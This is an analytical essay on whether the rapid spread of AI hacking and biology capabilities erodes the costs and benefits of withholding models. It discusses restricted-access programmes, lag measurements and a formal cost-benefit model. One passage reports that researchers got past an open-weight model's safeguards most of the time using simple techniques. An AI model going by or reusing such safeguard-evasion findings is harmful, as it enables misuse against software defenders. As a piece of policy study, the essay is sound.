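# Whether the Rapid Spread of AI Capabilities Shrinks the Costs and Benefits of Withholding Them Equally

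## What does it mean to withhold an AI capability that others will soon have?

AI developers sometimes withhold a model from most would-be users because they consider one of its abilities too dangerous to release widely. The US company Anthropic did so on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was very good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, the programs that use such flaws to break into systems. The company's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that in the weeks before the launch it had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, which had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, allowed an attacker to crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it.

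Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to the model: eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source code, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage to cover the work. The company's reason was that such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to developers with no commitment to deploying them safely, and defenders needed to reach the flaws first. On its project page, *Claude Project Glasswing*, it described this as giving defenders a head start, meaning a period in which they have a capability that attackers lack.

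Anthropic held the model back while predicting that doing so would stop mattering fairly soon. In June, it wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other AI companies would have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse.

Anthropic now sells two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5.2, which it released to all users in November 2026, blocks risky work in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 has those blocks relaxed and is available only to applicants who pass a verification programme (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI runs a similar scheme, Daybreak, under which its models refuse fewer requests from approved security teams. Access to its newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval.

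Withholding an AI capability protects the public until someone else offers it. It also burdens people with honest uses for the capability until they can get it elsewhere. If rivals catch up within months, both periods are short, but the costs and benefits do not necessarily shrink equally, so the case for withholding may become stronger or weaker.

### Withholding and the people it excludes

Withholding means keeping a capability from most users. A developer can do this by not releasing a model, by admitting only users it has checked, or by adding safeguards that block certain requests and leave the rest of the model open to all. Safeguards can be fairly narrow. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's product page, reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, so the blocks hinder a scientist doing that sort of work very little.

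Restrictions on a model can greatly limit its use to a security researcher. In August 2026, OpenAI measured how often its models went along with requests for advanced security work, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of the requests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for approved users only, completed 95.0%. The test is OpenAI's own, and it counts whether a model responds, not whether the work is good. On another OpenAI test, which asked models to find flaws and write them up, the restricted model did worse than the general one. Much of what unapproved users lack is therefore permission rather than capability, though the restricted model was also better at turning known flaws into working exploits.

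Some arrangements fall between withholding a capability and releasing it. Since August, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to have Mythos 5 scan their code and return a list of flaws with suggested fixes, without prompting the model themselves. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) justifies this on the grounds that most of the danger lies in direct access, where a malicious user can steer the model, and much less in a finished patch.

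Vetted users are the people or organisations that a developer has checked and admitted to a restricted capability. Excluded users are people who have a legitimate use for it but are not admitted, so the term does not cover the criminals the rules are meant to keep out. An independent researcher can apply for the lowest of the three tiers in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* with a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Only organisations can apply for the tiers that cover exploit development and penetration testing, which is attacking a system with its owner's permission to test its security. A six-month-old testing firm with no accreditation or publicly credited discoveries does not qualify for those tiers, even if its staff are skilled.

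The excluded group is large. By June Anthropic had admitted or was admitting about 200 organisations to Project Glasswing, but it estimated in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would likely need the most advanced tools. Simon Willison, a software developer who counted himself among those who were "not trusted partners", still found the security risks credible and called extra time for the trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off".

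### How a capability spreads

Diffusion is the spread of a capability to other developers, to open-weight models and to cheaper hardware. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its developer has published its parameters, the numbers that training produces. The developer cannot monitor or recall downloaded copies, and a small team can often remove their safeguards cheaply.

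Falling costs drive much of the spread of AI capabilities. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that took at least $4.6 million of computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed it could match that performance for a tenth of the cost. Capabilities can also spread against a developer's wishes. Meta once gave its Llama model only to researchers who asked for it, but the model leaked online within about a week.

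The lag is the time between a capability's first appearance and its availability from another source, and it can differ from one user to another. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber in November 2026, it, like Anthropic, limited initial access to a small number of approved customers for fear of what the model could do in the wrong hands, as Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*. A freelance tester whom Anthropic had turned away and OpenAI had not approved still could not use either company's model, so for that tester the lag continued.

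A person's wait ends when they have an adequate substitute, meaning another system good enough for the task they have in mind. Someone who wants a routine code review may already have a substitute, since Anthropic advises that its generally available models are adequate for that. A team authorized to test a power grid's control systems may not have one for a long time. Attackers' needs also vary, and a thief whose targets run old software with well-known vulnerabilities can manage with a far weaker model than Mythos.

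### Marginal risk

How much withholding a capability improves safety depends on what else people can use. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI in a 2024 paper on the societal impact of open foundation models, which are large general-purpose models with public weights. They argued that many warnings about these models described a danger without comparing it to anything. In their view, a decision to release a model should depend on its marginal risk, meaning the risk the release adds beyond what people can already do with other tools, such as closed models or web search.

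Suppose that criminals using existing tools carry out 100 successful attacks each month, and that they would carry out 130 with a developer's new model. The marginal risk of releasing the model is 30 attacks a month, so withholding it can prevent at most 30. Now suppose a rival publishes an equally capable open-weight model. Attacks rise to 130 whatever the first developer does. The first developer's model is as dangerous as before, and the public is worse off, but the marginal risk of releasing that model and the safety value of withholding it have both fallen to roughly zero.

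Marginal risk therefore depends on when it is measured. Releasing a model today can be harmful even if a rival model is due next spring, but a high marginal risk today is not evidence that the risk will still be high then. When many developers use this measure, each comparing its model with the last one somebody else released, each can truthfully report that it is adding little risk while the total rises with every release.

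The same comparison applies to excluded users. A researcher who cannot use Mythos loses only the difference between what Mythos would have done for them and what the next best tool does. Bernardi and colleagues call the underlying difficulty a use-misuse trade-off. A model that refuses questions about virology may hinder a bioterrorist, but it may also hinder students and scientists working on a disease. As substitutes become available, the refusal hinders both the bioterrorist and the legitimate users less.

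### The adaptation buffer

If the protection is temporary, its value depends partly on what people do while it lasts. Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, built a strategy around this point in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models away from malicious people indefinitely, much as governments try to keep nuclear weapons from spreading.

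Her objection starts from two cost trends. Training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, while matching any fixed level of performance quickly gets cheaper. She writes that often only a couple of years pass between when a task needs a world-class computing cluster and when it can run on a high-end gaming chip. Helping a novice attack a power grid takes a fixed level of performance, so a government that tried to deny everyone that ability would have to watch more people and machines each year, and would still succeed less and less.

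Toner proposes treating the gap between the leading models and the widespread ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which society knows what bad actors will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Preparing includes using the new models for defence, but also training the operators of critical infrastructure, planning for recovery after a large attack, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. Much of this requires no access to the withheld model.

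The buffer and the lag need not be the same length, because preparation can begin as soon as somebody clearly forecasts a capability, which may be well before any model has it. In Toner's view, either delaying the capability's wide release or forecasting it earlier would lengthen the buffer. She supports modest delay and objects only to treating it as a permanent barrier. She acknowledges that the plan could fail because the buffer is too short, the necessary changes are too hard, or a new technique suddenly makes models that have already spread much better at hacking.

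Both large US programmes now rest on similar reasoning. Anthropic has said Glasswing gives defenders "a window of time", and OpenAI wrote in August of a narrowing window. Neither company has shown that the window is long enough. In its April announcement, Anthropic wrote that defending the world's digital infrastructure might take years, and that AI capabilities were likely to advance substantially within months.

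### The equal-shrinkage claim

The equal-shrinkage claim is the claim that a shorter lag reduces the costs and the benefits of withholding by the same proportion. Its best case needs only a few assumptions. Let withholding prevent a steady amount of harm, *b*, in each month, and let it cost excluded users a steady amount, *c*, in each month. Let both effects stop on the same day, when an adequate substitute reaches everyone, after a lag of *L* months. The net value of withholding is then

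(*b* − *c*) × *L*.

If *L* falls from 24 months to 6, the harm prevented and the burden both fall by three quarters. Less is at stake, but this doesn't change whether withholding is worth doing.

The claim is a serious objection to two common arguments. Opponents of a restriction argue that it achieves almost nothing because others will have the capability in a few months anyway. Supporters reply that, for the same reason, the people excluded have little to complain about. Each side uses the short delay to discount the other side's concern but not its own. Anyone who accepts the reasoning behind marginal risk should discount both, in which case fast diffusion by itself seems to favour neither release nor restriction.

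Three kinds of case challenge the claim that rapid spread shrinks the costs and benefits of withholding a capability equally. The first involves excluded users with urgent needs. Hospital security staff responding to a break-in need help that day, and a substitute that arrives in six months is as useless to them as one that arrives in two years. A shorter delay does not reduce their loss, but it does reduce the protection that excluding them was meant to provide.

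A month-by-month count of the attacks that withholding prevents may greatly overstate *b* if attackers are willing to wait. A gang that plans to extort money with a new capability can usually do it as well in October as in April. If it waits, withholding has only delayed its attacks, unless defenders used the time to fix the vulnerabilities it planned to exploit.

Harm may also be concentrated in the first weeks after a capability becomes widely available. At that point, many flaws still have no fix, and many users have not installed the fixes that exist (the time between when a fix is published and when it is installed is the patch gap). Attacks could decline as repairs catch up, in which case there is no steady monthly rate of harm to multiply by *L*. A delay of a few weeks might prevent most of the early attacks if defenders can finish the important repairs in that time, but might only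 postpone them if defenders need a year.

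## How soon do others have it?

In most measurements from 2026, the best open-weight models are two to seven months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private and sell access. The gap varies with the ability and the tests used. It covers only the time until a rival model comes out, which can be well before a particular person can use it.

### How researchers measure the lag

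The usual method is to count back from an open-weight model's release to the release of the first closed model that scored as well. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The gap in score was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, gives an average of around three months for October 2025.

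A newer measurement found a shorter lag for one model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different composite score, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched Claude Fable 5.1. Claude Fable 5.1 was 64 days old when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no open-weight model had scored higher. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was about six months behind. Raschka counted only publicly available closed models and noted that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic, for example, had used Mythos Preview for weeks before announcing it.

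Public benchmarks may also make the lag look too short. Across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models earlier in 2026 were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private ones. Developers may be training on the public questions, either deliberately or by failing to filter them out of the training data. Part of the difference could also come from how the private tests are run, since testers often use outside hosting firms, and a faulty installation can lower a model's score.

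The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar discrepancy with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI wrote and kept private.

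### The lag in hacking ability

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares the hacking ability of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with that of older models. AISI first gave them 70 short tasks, each testing a skill such as attacking a website or working out how a program functions without its source code. The easiest tasks suit a technical person who knows little about security, and the hardest normally call for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

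AISI then had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, perhaps because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or was poor at sustaining a long plan. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the results from the 70 tasks because it has only a few such networks. The network also had no active defenders.

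AISI used the two tests to estimate a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

The lag in hacking ability can be longer or shorter than the overall lag. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall but four months behind on cyber. Epoch AI's figures show a longer lag on cyber than overall. In October, it put the best open-weight model, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber, as Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

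A model's general score can be misleading about its hacking ability. By Raschka's measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind when it came out. But when the British and American institutes tested its hacking ability in July, it scored 32.2% overall, while top US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Moonshot then deliberately reduced the offensive cyber ability of the next version, K3.1 Pro. The 64-day lag is therefore a very poor guide to how soon attackers will have a better tool.

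All these figures give the age of the closed model that today's open-weight models have matched. A developer deciding whether to withhold a new model needs to know how long others will take to match that one, which can be much shorter or longer when progress comes in jumps. AISI considers Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen, and it warned that its July estimate did not predict how soon open-weight models would make the same jumps.

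Whether GLM-5.3 has since done so depends on the standard. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, wrote for Anthropic in late September that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's had arrived, citing GLM-5.3's ability, like Mythos Preview's, to build working exploits from start to finish without help. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a score of 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, against 165 for Mythos Preview and 171 for the best closed models in October, though some scores come from only a few tests.

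The lag was less than six months by Anthropic's standard, but by Epoch AI's it had already passed six months and had not ended. The security firm Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 trailed the leading models. It completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, which was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

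### When a closed rival catches up

Closed rivals can catch up much faster. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI had far too little time to build it in response, so the two companies must have been developing similar capabilities in parallel.

GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while a newer version of Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10. That version also completed a second simulated network, which no model had done before. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% to GPT-5.5's 40.7% at turning browser flaws into exploits, but GPT-5.5 did somewhat better on a set of hacking puzzles.

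CAISI switched off the outer layer of safeguards on both models to measure what they could do. The public version of GPT-5.5 has that layer on, so these scores do not show that everyone shut out of Mythos Preview had a substitute by the end of April. OpenAI can also monitor its customers, close their accounts and tighten the safeguards later. A rival that keeps its model closed can therefore give the people it approves a substitute while still obstructing attackers.

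An open-weight developer has much less control. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to build an exploit when asked without a stated criminal purpose. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time using simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude models with safeguards. So when people say that others will have a capability in a few months, it matters a good deal whether they mean closed or open-weight developers.

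### From release to use

Not everyone can use a model on the day its weights are published. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes. Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI, according to Northflank, a company that helps customers host models. But the chip maker AMD set it up on only eight of its large data-centre chips, though without aiming for the best performance. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes getting it to work on 16 Nvidia chips across two machines, although one of the two software packages tested failed while loading the weights. Even the smallest of these systems is far more powerful than a home computer, and setting one up takes skill.

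Most people don't need their own hardware because they can pay someone else to run the model. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens (the word fragments a model processes) and $15 per million output tokens, according to Yotta Labs (2026), a computing provider. But the host can see the customer's data and cut off access, which may rule out a hosted model for a hospital with confidential records or a gang that wants to leave no trace. People who need to run a model privately on cheap hardware have to wait longer. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the best models' performance within a year.

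Once a model is running, cost is a fairly small obstacle. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, a full-length attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28. Cheaper models can therefore bring an old capability to many more people without shortening the lag behind the newest one. But the low price does little for someone who needs the later steps of an attack that the cheap model cannot complete.

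Legal terms can delay some users too. According to *GLM-5.3*, by the consultancy noze, the model's licence requires some companies with revenue above $10 billion over twelve months to pass a security review by Z.ai before using it commercially, but is permissive for nearly everyone else. Such terms restrict companies that follow the law, but they don't stop a criminal who has downloaded the weights.

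How soon others have a substitute depends as much on the task as on any of this. On CyberGym, a benchmark that tests how well models find known security flaws, GLM-5.3 beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Z.ai's own tests, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Someone who only needs to find known flaws may have had an adequate substitute as soon as GLM-5.3 came out, but someone who needs to carry an attack through a whole network may still not have one.

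### Biology

We can't assume the cyber figures apply to biology, the other area in which Anthropic restricts its models. AISI says its results support no inferences about other capabilities. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on sensitive biological questions, and the model answered more of them, and in more detail, than US models did. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test shows that GLM-5.2 refuses less often but not how far behind US models it is in biology.

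General science tests provide only weak evidence about biological capabilities. On a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Mythos Preview 92.9%, a difference within the margin of error. Both scores are so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish the models well, and answering exam questions is very different from guiding someone through laboratory work. A person who wanted to make a pathogen would also need equipment, materials and practical skill, which downloading a model does not provide. A developer withholding a biological capability has no good reason to assume that the protection will run out in six months.

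### How withholding affects the lag

The lag is fixed in the simple formula for the value of withholding, but a developer's decision can change it. A rival can catch up through distillation, which means sending many questions to another company's model and training its own model on the answers. This requires access to the model, though not to its parameters, so withholding makes copying harder.

Suppose a general release would allow a rival to publish an open-weight equivalent in four months, and withholding the model would push this back to seven. Withholding would then keep the capability from most people for seven months, but it would also delay the open-weight version, which nobody can monitor or recall, by three months. Releasing the model behind safeguards would lose that delay, even if the safeguards stopped every attacker who tried to use the model directly.

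The lag measurements do not show how large this effect is. GLM-5.3 came within five points of Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cyber index, even though Anthropic had never offered it to the public. Copying may still have played a part, since several companies were selling strong closed models by then.

Announcing a withheld model can shorten the lag. When Anthropic described what Mythos Preview could do, its competitors learned that such a model was possible and that organisations badly wanted one. Many of those organisations could not get it from Anthropic, which left potential customers for its competitors. Axios reported in August that Chinese developers were tuning open-weight models for cyber tasks while some US companies slowed their releases. The timing is only weak evidence that withholding spurred rivals on, because Z.ai already had the strongest open-weight model for cyber work in June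 and may have been heading in that direction anyway.

The lag would be longer if several developers held back, and some have. OpenAI limits access to its strongest cyber model, Moonshot weakened K3.1 Pro, and Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by about two weeks, as KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports. Governments have done little to coordinate such restraint. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, but it reportedly does not yet cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

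### "Someone else will release it anyway"

A developer that expects rivals to catch up may conclude that holding back is pointless. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of reasoning in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). One of his cases is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons because somebody else would do the work if he turned it down.

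In Glover's best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. If every bandit eats one bowl, each has left one villager hungry. If every bandit instead takes a single bean from each bowl, the villagers end up just as hungry, but each bandit can say that he has made no difference to anyone, because nobody would notice the loss of one bean. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for his share of the total harm, even though the share is too small for any villager to detect.

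Releasing a model differs from the bean raid because one release can do nearly all the damage. It would be odd to hold each of five developers responsible for a fifth of the harm when any of them could have caused it alone. But developers can still make the bandits' mistake of considering each decision separately.

Suppose five developers reach the same capability in months 0, 1, 3, 6 and 18, and each publishes its weights immediately unless it chooses to hold back. If only the first holds back, the public gains one month before the weights are available. If only the second, third or fourth holds back, the public gains nothing, because the first has already published. If the first three are already holding back, the fourth adds 12 months by joining them, which brings the total gain to 18 months.

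"Someone else will" is a prediction about other developers, and it may come true only because they all believe it. Sometimes it is true whatever they believe. If a second developer is certain to publish next month, the first can gain only a month by waiting, even if both could have gained much more by waiting together. The prediction must also be about the same capability. If a rival's model is weaker or has effective safeguards, withholding the stronger or less guarded one still provides some protection.

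Glover also thought that people who say their actions make no difference tend to overlook side effects, including their influence on others. Moonshot curbed its model's hacking ability about six months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. There is no public evidence on whether Anthropic's example contributed to that decision, but if it did, Anthropic's restraint achieved more than one would estimate from the length of its lead alone.

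## When do costs and benefits shrink in proportion?

People on both sides of the dispute over restriction point to the short wait. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argued against restricting closed models partly because open-weight ones were only a few months behind. A few days earlier, OpenAI had limited its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to customers whom the Trump administration had approved. It called this a temporary step towards broader availability "in the coming weeks", according to O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. A short wait limits both the protection a restriction provides and the burden it imposes, but Saxe considers only the effect on protection and OpenAI only the effect on the burden. A simple model shows when the two effects cancel out.

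### A model with one lag

Suppose that everyone, attackers and excluded users alike, gets an adequate substitute on the same day, *L* months after withholding begins. Let *b*(*t*) be the harm that withholding avoids per month at time *t*, and let *c*(*t*) be the monthly loss to excluded users at that time, in the same units. The totals over the whole lag are

*B*(*L*) = ∫₀ᴸ *b*(*t*) d*t* and *C*(*L*) = ∫₀ᴸ *c*(*t*) d*t*.

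The integrals add up the monthly amounts from the start until month *L*. Both totals stop growing then because the withheld model would no longer give anyone anything they lack.

The equal-shrinkage claim requires *B*(*L*)/*C*(*L*) to be the same for every lag *L*, which happens if and only if *b*(*t*)/*c*(*t*) is constant. If *b*(*t*) is always *k* times *c*(*t*), then *B*(*L*) is *k* times *C*(*L*) for every lag. Conversely, if *B*(*L*) is *k* times *C*(*L*) for every lag, then lengthening the lag by a day must add *k* times as much to *B* as to *C*, so the benefit on each day is *k* times the cost on that day.

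The rates don't have to be steady. If the harm avoided fell from 10 units in the first month to 5 in the second and 2.5 in the third, while the losses fell from 6 to 3 to 1.5, the ratio would stay at 5 to 3. Discounting later effects doesn't change the ratio either, as long as the same discount rate applies to harms and losses, because it multiplies *b*(*t*) and *c*(*t*) by the same factor at each moment. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) includes a discount rate in its model of AI release.

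However, an exactly constant ratio would be a coincidence, because there is no obvious reason for the harm avoided and the losses to rise and fall together. The harm avoided depends on what attackers would have done and how quickly defenders can use their head start, while the losses depend on what work the excluded users have and how urgent it is.

### What the last months contribute

A slightly shorter lag removes only the end of the period. It cuts benefits proportionally more than costs when

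*b*(*L*)/*B*(*L*) > *c*(*L*)/*C*(*L*).

The left side is the final month's share of the total benefit so far, and the right side is its share of the total cost. If the final month accounts for 15% of the benefits but only 8% of the costs, losing it lowers the ratio of benefits to costs and weakens the case for withholding. Losing it improves the ratio if the shares are reversed.

This test works for small changes. For a large cut, such as from 12 months to 4, the Gromov theorem can help. Bitsouni, Gialelis and Marinescu (2022) prove in *Generalized fraction rules for monotonicity with higher antiderivatives and derivatives* that if the ratio of two functions steadily rises, the ratio of their integrals rises too, and likewise for a steady fall. The function in the denominator must keep the same sign, so costs must stay positive. Any shortening of the lag therefore lowers *B*/*C* if *b*(*t*)/*c*(*t*)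 rises over time, and raises it if *b*(*t*)/*c*(*t*) falls.

This is because *B*(*L*)/*C*(*L*) is an average of the monthly ratios, weighted by each month's cost. If the monthly ratio rises over time, cutting off the last months removes the highest ratios and lowers the average. If it rises and then falls, one has to compare the totals.

In a recent model of AI release, the benefits of delay level off while the costs keep growing. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a developer that gives defenders a new AI model some weeks before attackers can get it. Each week of delay costs 0.05 units. In a case modelled on the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best delay is 24 weeks, which leaves defenders 3.48 units better off than an immediate public release would. The gain averages about 0.145 units a week, but a 25th week would add no more than the 0.05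 it costs. Cutting the delay from 25 weeks to 24 would therefore save 4% of the cost and lose less than 1.5% of the benefit.

These figures illustrate a pattern rather than measure it. Landolt and colleagues found no public data on the cost of delay, so they tried a range of values and picked one. They took the success rates of attackers and defenders from a panel of language models playing security experts. The cost they use is the developer's cost of holding a model back, which may grow quite differently from the losses of excluded users.

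### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, because nobody has good measurements of *b*(*t*). *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) found too little research to characterise the marginal risk of open models in areas such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) found that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what is already available.

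Suppose withholding prevents 10 units of harm a month and deprives excluded users of 6 units of benefit a month, and the lag falls from 12 months to 4. The first row of the table shows the result, and each other row changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Benefit − cost over 12 months | Benefit − cost over 4 months | Ratio of benefit to cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady benefit of 10 and cost of 6 a month | 120 − 72 = 48 | 40 − 24 = 16 | 1.67, then 1.67 |
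| A fixed vetting cost of 20 as well | 120 − 92 = 28 | 40 − 44 = −4 | 1.30, then 0.91 |
| Cost of 30 in the first month and 3 a month after | 120 − 63 = 57 | 40 − 39 = 1 | 1.90, then 1.03 |
| Benefit starts only after three months | 90 − 72 = 18 | 10 − 24 = −14 | 1.25, then 0.42 |
| Benefit of 40 in the first month and 5 a month after | 95 − 72 = 23 | 55 − 24 = 31 | 1.32, then 2.29 |

With steady rates, the benefit, the cost and the net gain all fall by two thirds, as the equal-shrinkage claim predicts.

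Costs could be high early on if many excluded users had urgent work when the capability first appeared. With a 12-month lag, withholding then does better than in the steady case, because the later months add so little cost. But shortening the lag to four months removes only those low-cost months. Of the 39 units of cost that remain, 30 fall in the first month, and the net gain almost disappears.

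Withholding might stop no attacks for the first three months, while defenders scan their code and install fixes, but excluded users would bear losses from the first day. A four-month lag would then bring one month of benefit and four months of cost, and withholding would break even only if the lag lasted seven and a half months.

If the benefit comes early instead, a shorter lag can strengthen the case for withholding a capability until others have it. After the first month, withholding avoids 5 units of harm a month and costs 6, so each further month makes things worse by 1. A four-month lag cuts out eight of these months, so the net gain rises from 23 to 31.

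But the developer can release the model before rivals catch up. In the early-benefit case, it would do best to withhold the model for one month and then release it, for a net gain of 34, whether rivals were 4 months behind or 12. In this analysis, a longer lead hurts the developer only if it keeps withholding the model after the restriction has stopped being worthwhile.

### Fixed costs of vetting

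Vetting takes effort no matter how long the resulting access stays valuable. OpenAI's *Enterprise Trusted Access for Cyber*, an application form for organisations, requires applicants to complete every part and answer further questions before and after they get access. Incomplete or inaccurate answers can delay an application or cause it to fail. Individuals can apply too, but OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, a help page, says that approval is not automatic. Some applicants will therefore put in the effort of applying and still not get access.

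If *F* is the fixed cost and the monthly rates are steady, the net value of withholding is

(*b* − *c*) × *L* − *F*.

This is positive only if *L* is greater than *F*/(*b* − *c*). In the example, the fixed cost is 20 and the net monthly gain is 4, so withholding with vetting is worthwhile only if the lag exceeds five months. The smaller the net monthly gain, the longer the lag must be to make up for the fixed cost.

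The result also depends on how many models each approval covers. If one approval gave access to five successive models, the cost per model would be only 4 units instead of 20, and withholding for four months would produce a net gain of 12 instead of a net loss of 4. OpenAI requires separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, so at least part of its vetting cost recurs. A developer that expects short lags has good reason to let approvals carry over to later models where it is safe to do so.

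A review of fixed length also takes up a larger share of a shorter lag. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for the government to vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before their public release, as O'Brien reported. A full 30-day review takes up about a twelfth of a 12-month lag but a quarter of a four-month one. The AI policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), wrote that developers recover much of the cost of training a model in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay is expensive.

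This lost revenue is a cost to developers, not to excluded users. It belongs in the calculation if the question is whether withholding is worthwhile for everyone it affects. But if the question is whether protecting the public justifies the burden on excluded users, adding developers' lost revenue to *c*(*t*) would overstate that burden.

### Ratio, sign and stakes

The claim that a short lag "changes nothing" could mean that the ratio of benefits to costs stays the same, or only that the lag doesn't change whether withholding is the better choice. Both are easy to confuse with the much weaker claim that the stakes get smaller.

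If the ratio of benefits to costs stays the same, so does the decision about whether to withhold, because withholding has a positive net value exactly when the ratio is above 1. But the decision can also stay the same when the ratio changes a lot. With high early costs, the ratio falls from 1.90 to 1.03, and withholding is still just worthwhile. Showing that costs and benefits shrink unequally is therefore not enough to overturn a decision. If withholding avoided 100 units of harm a month instead of 10, the fixed vetting cost of 20 would still change the ratio, but the net gain over four months would be 356.

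The stakes, meaning the total benefits and total costs, get smaller in every row of the table, as they must when a shorter lag removes months that had both. Lower stakes are a reason to spend less time on the decision, but they don't favour either option. They may also still be high. If each unit of harm were a hospital forced to close its emergency department, the 40 units that withholding avoids in four months would matter a great deal.

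### What the model leaves out

It is a strong assumption that attackers and excluded users find substitutes after the same lag. If their lags differ, the benefits of withholding end on a different date from the losses, and the two totals can change independently.

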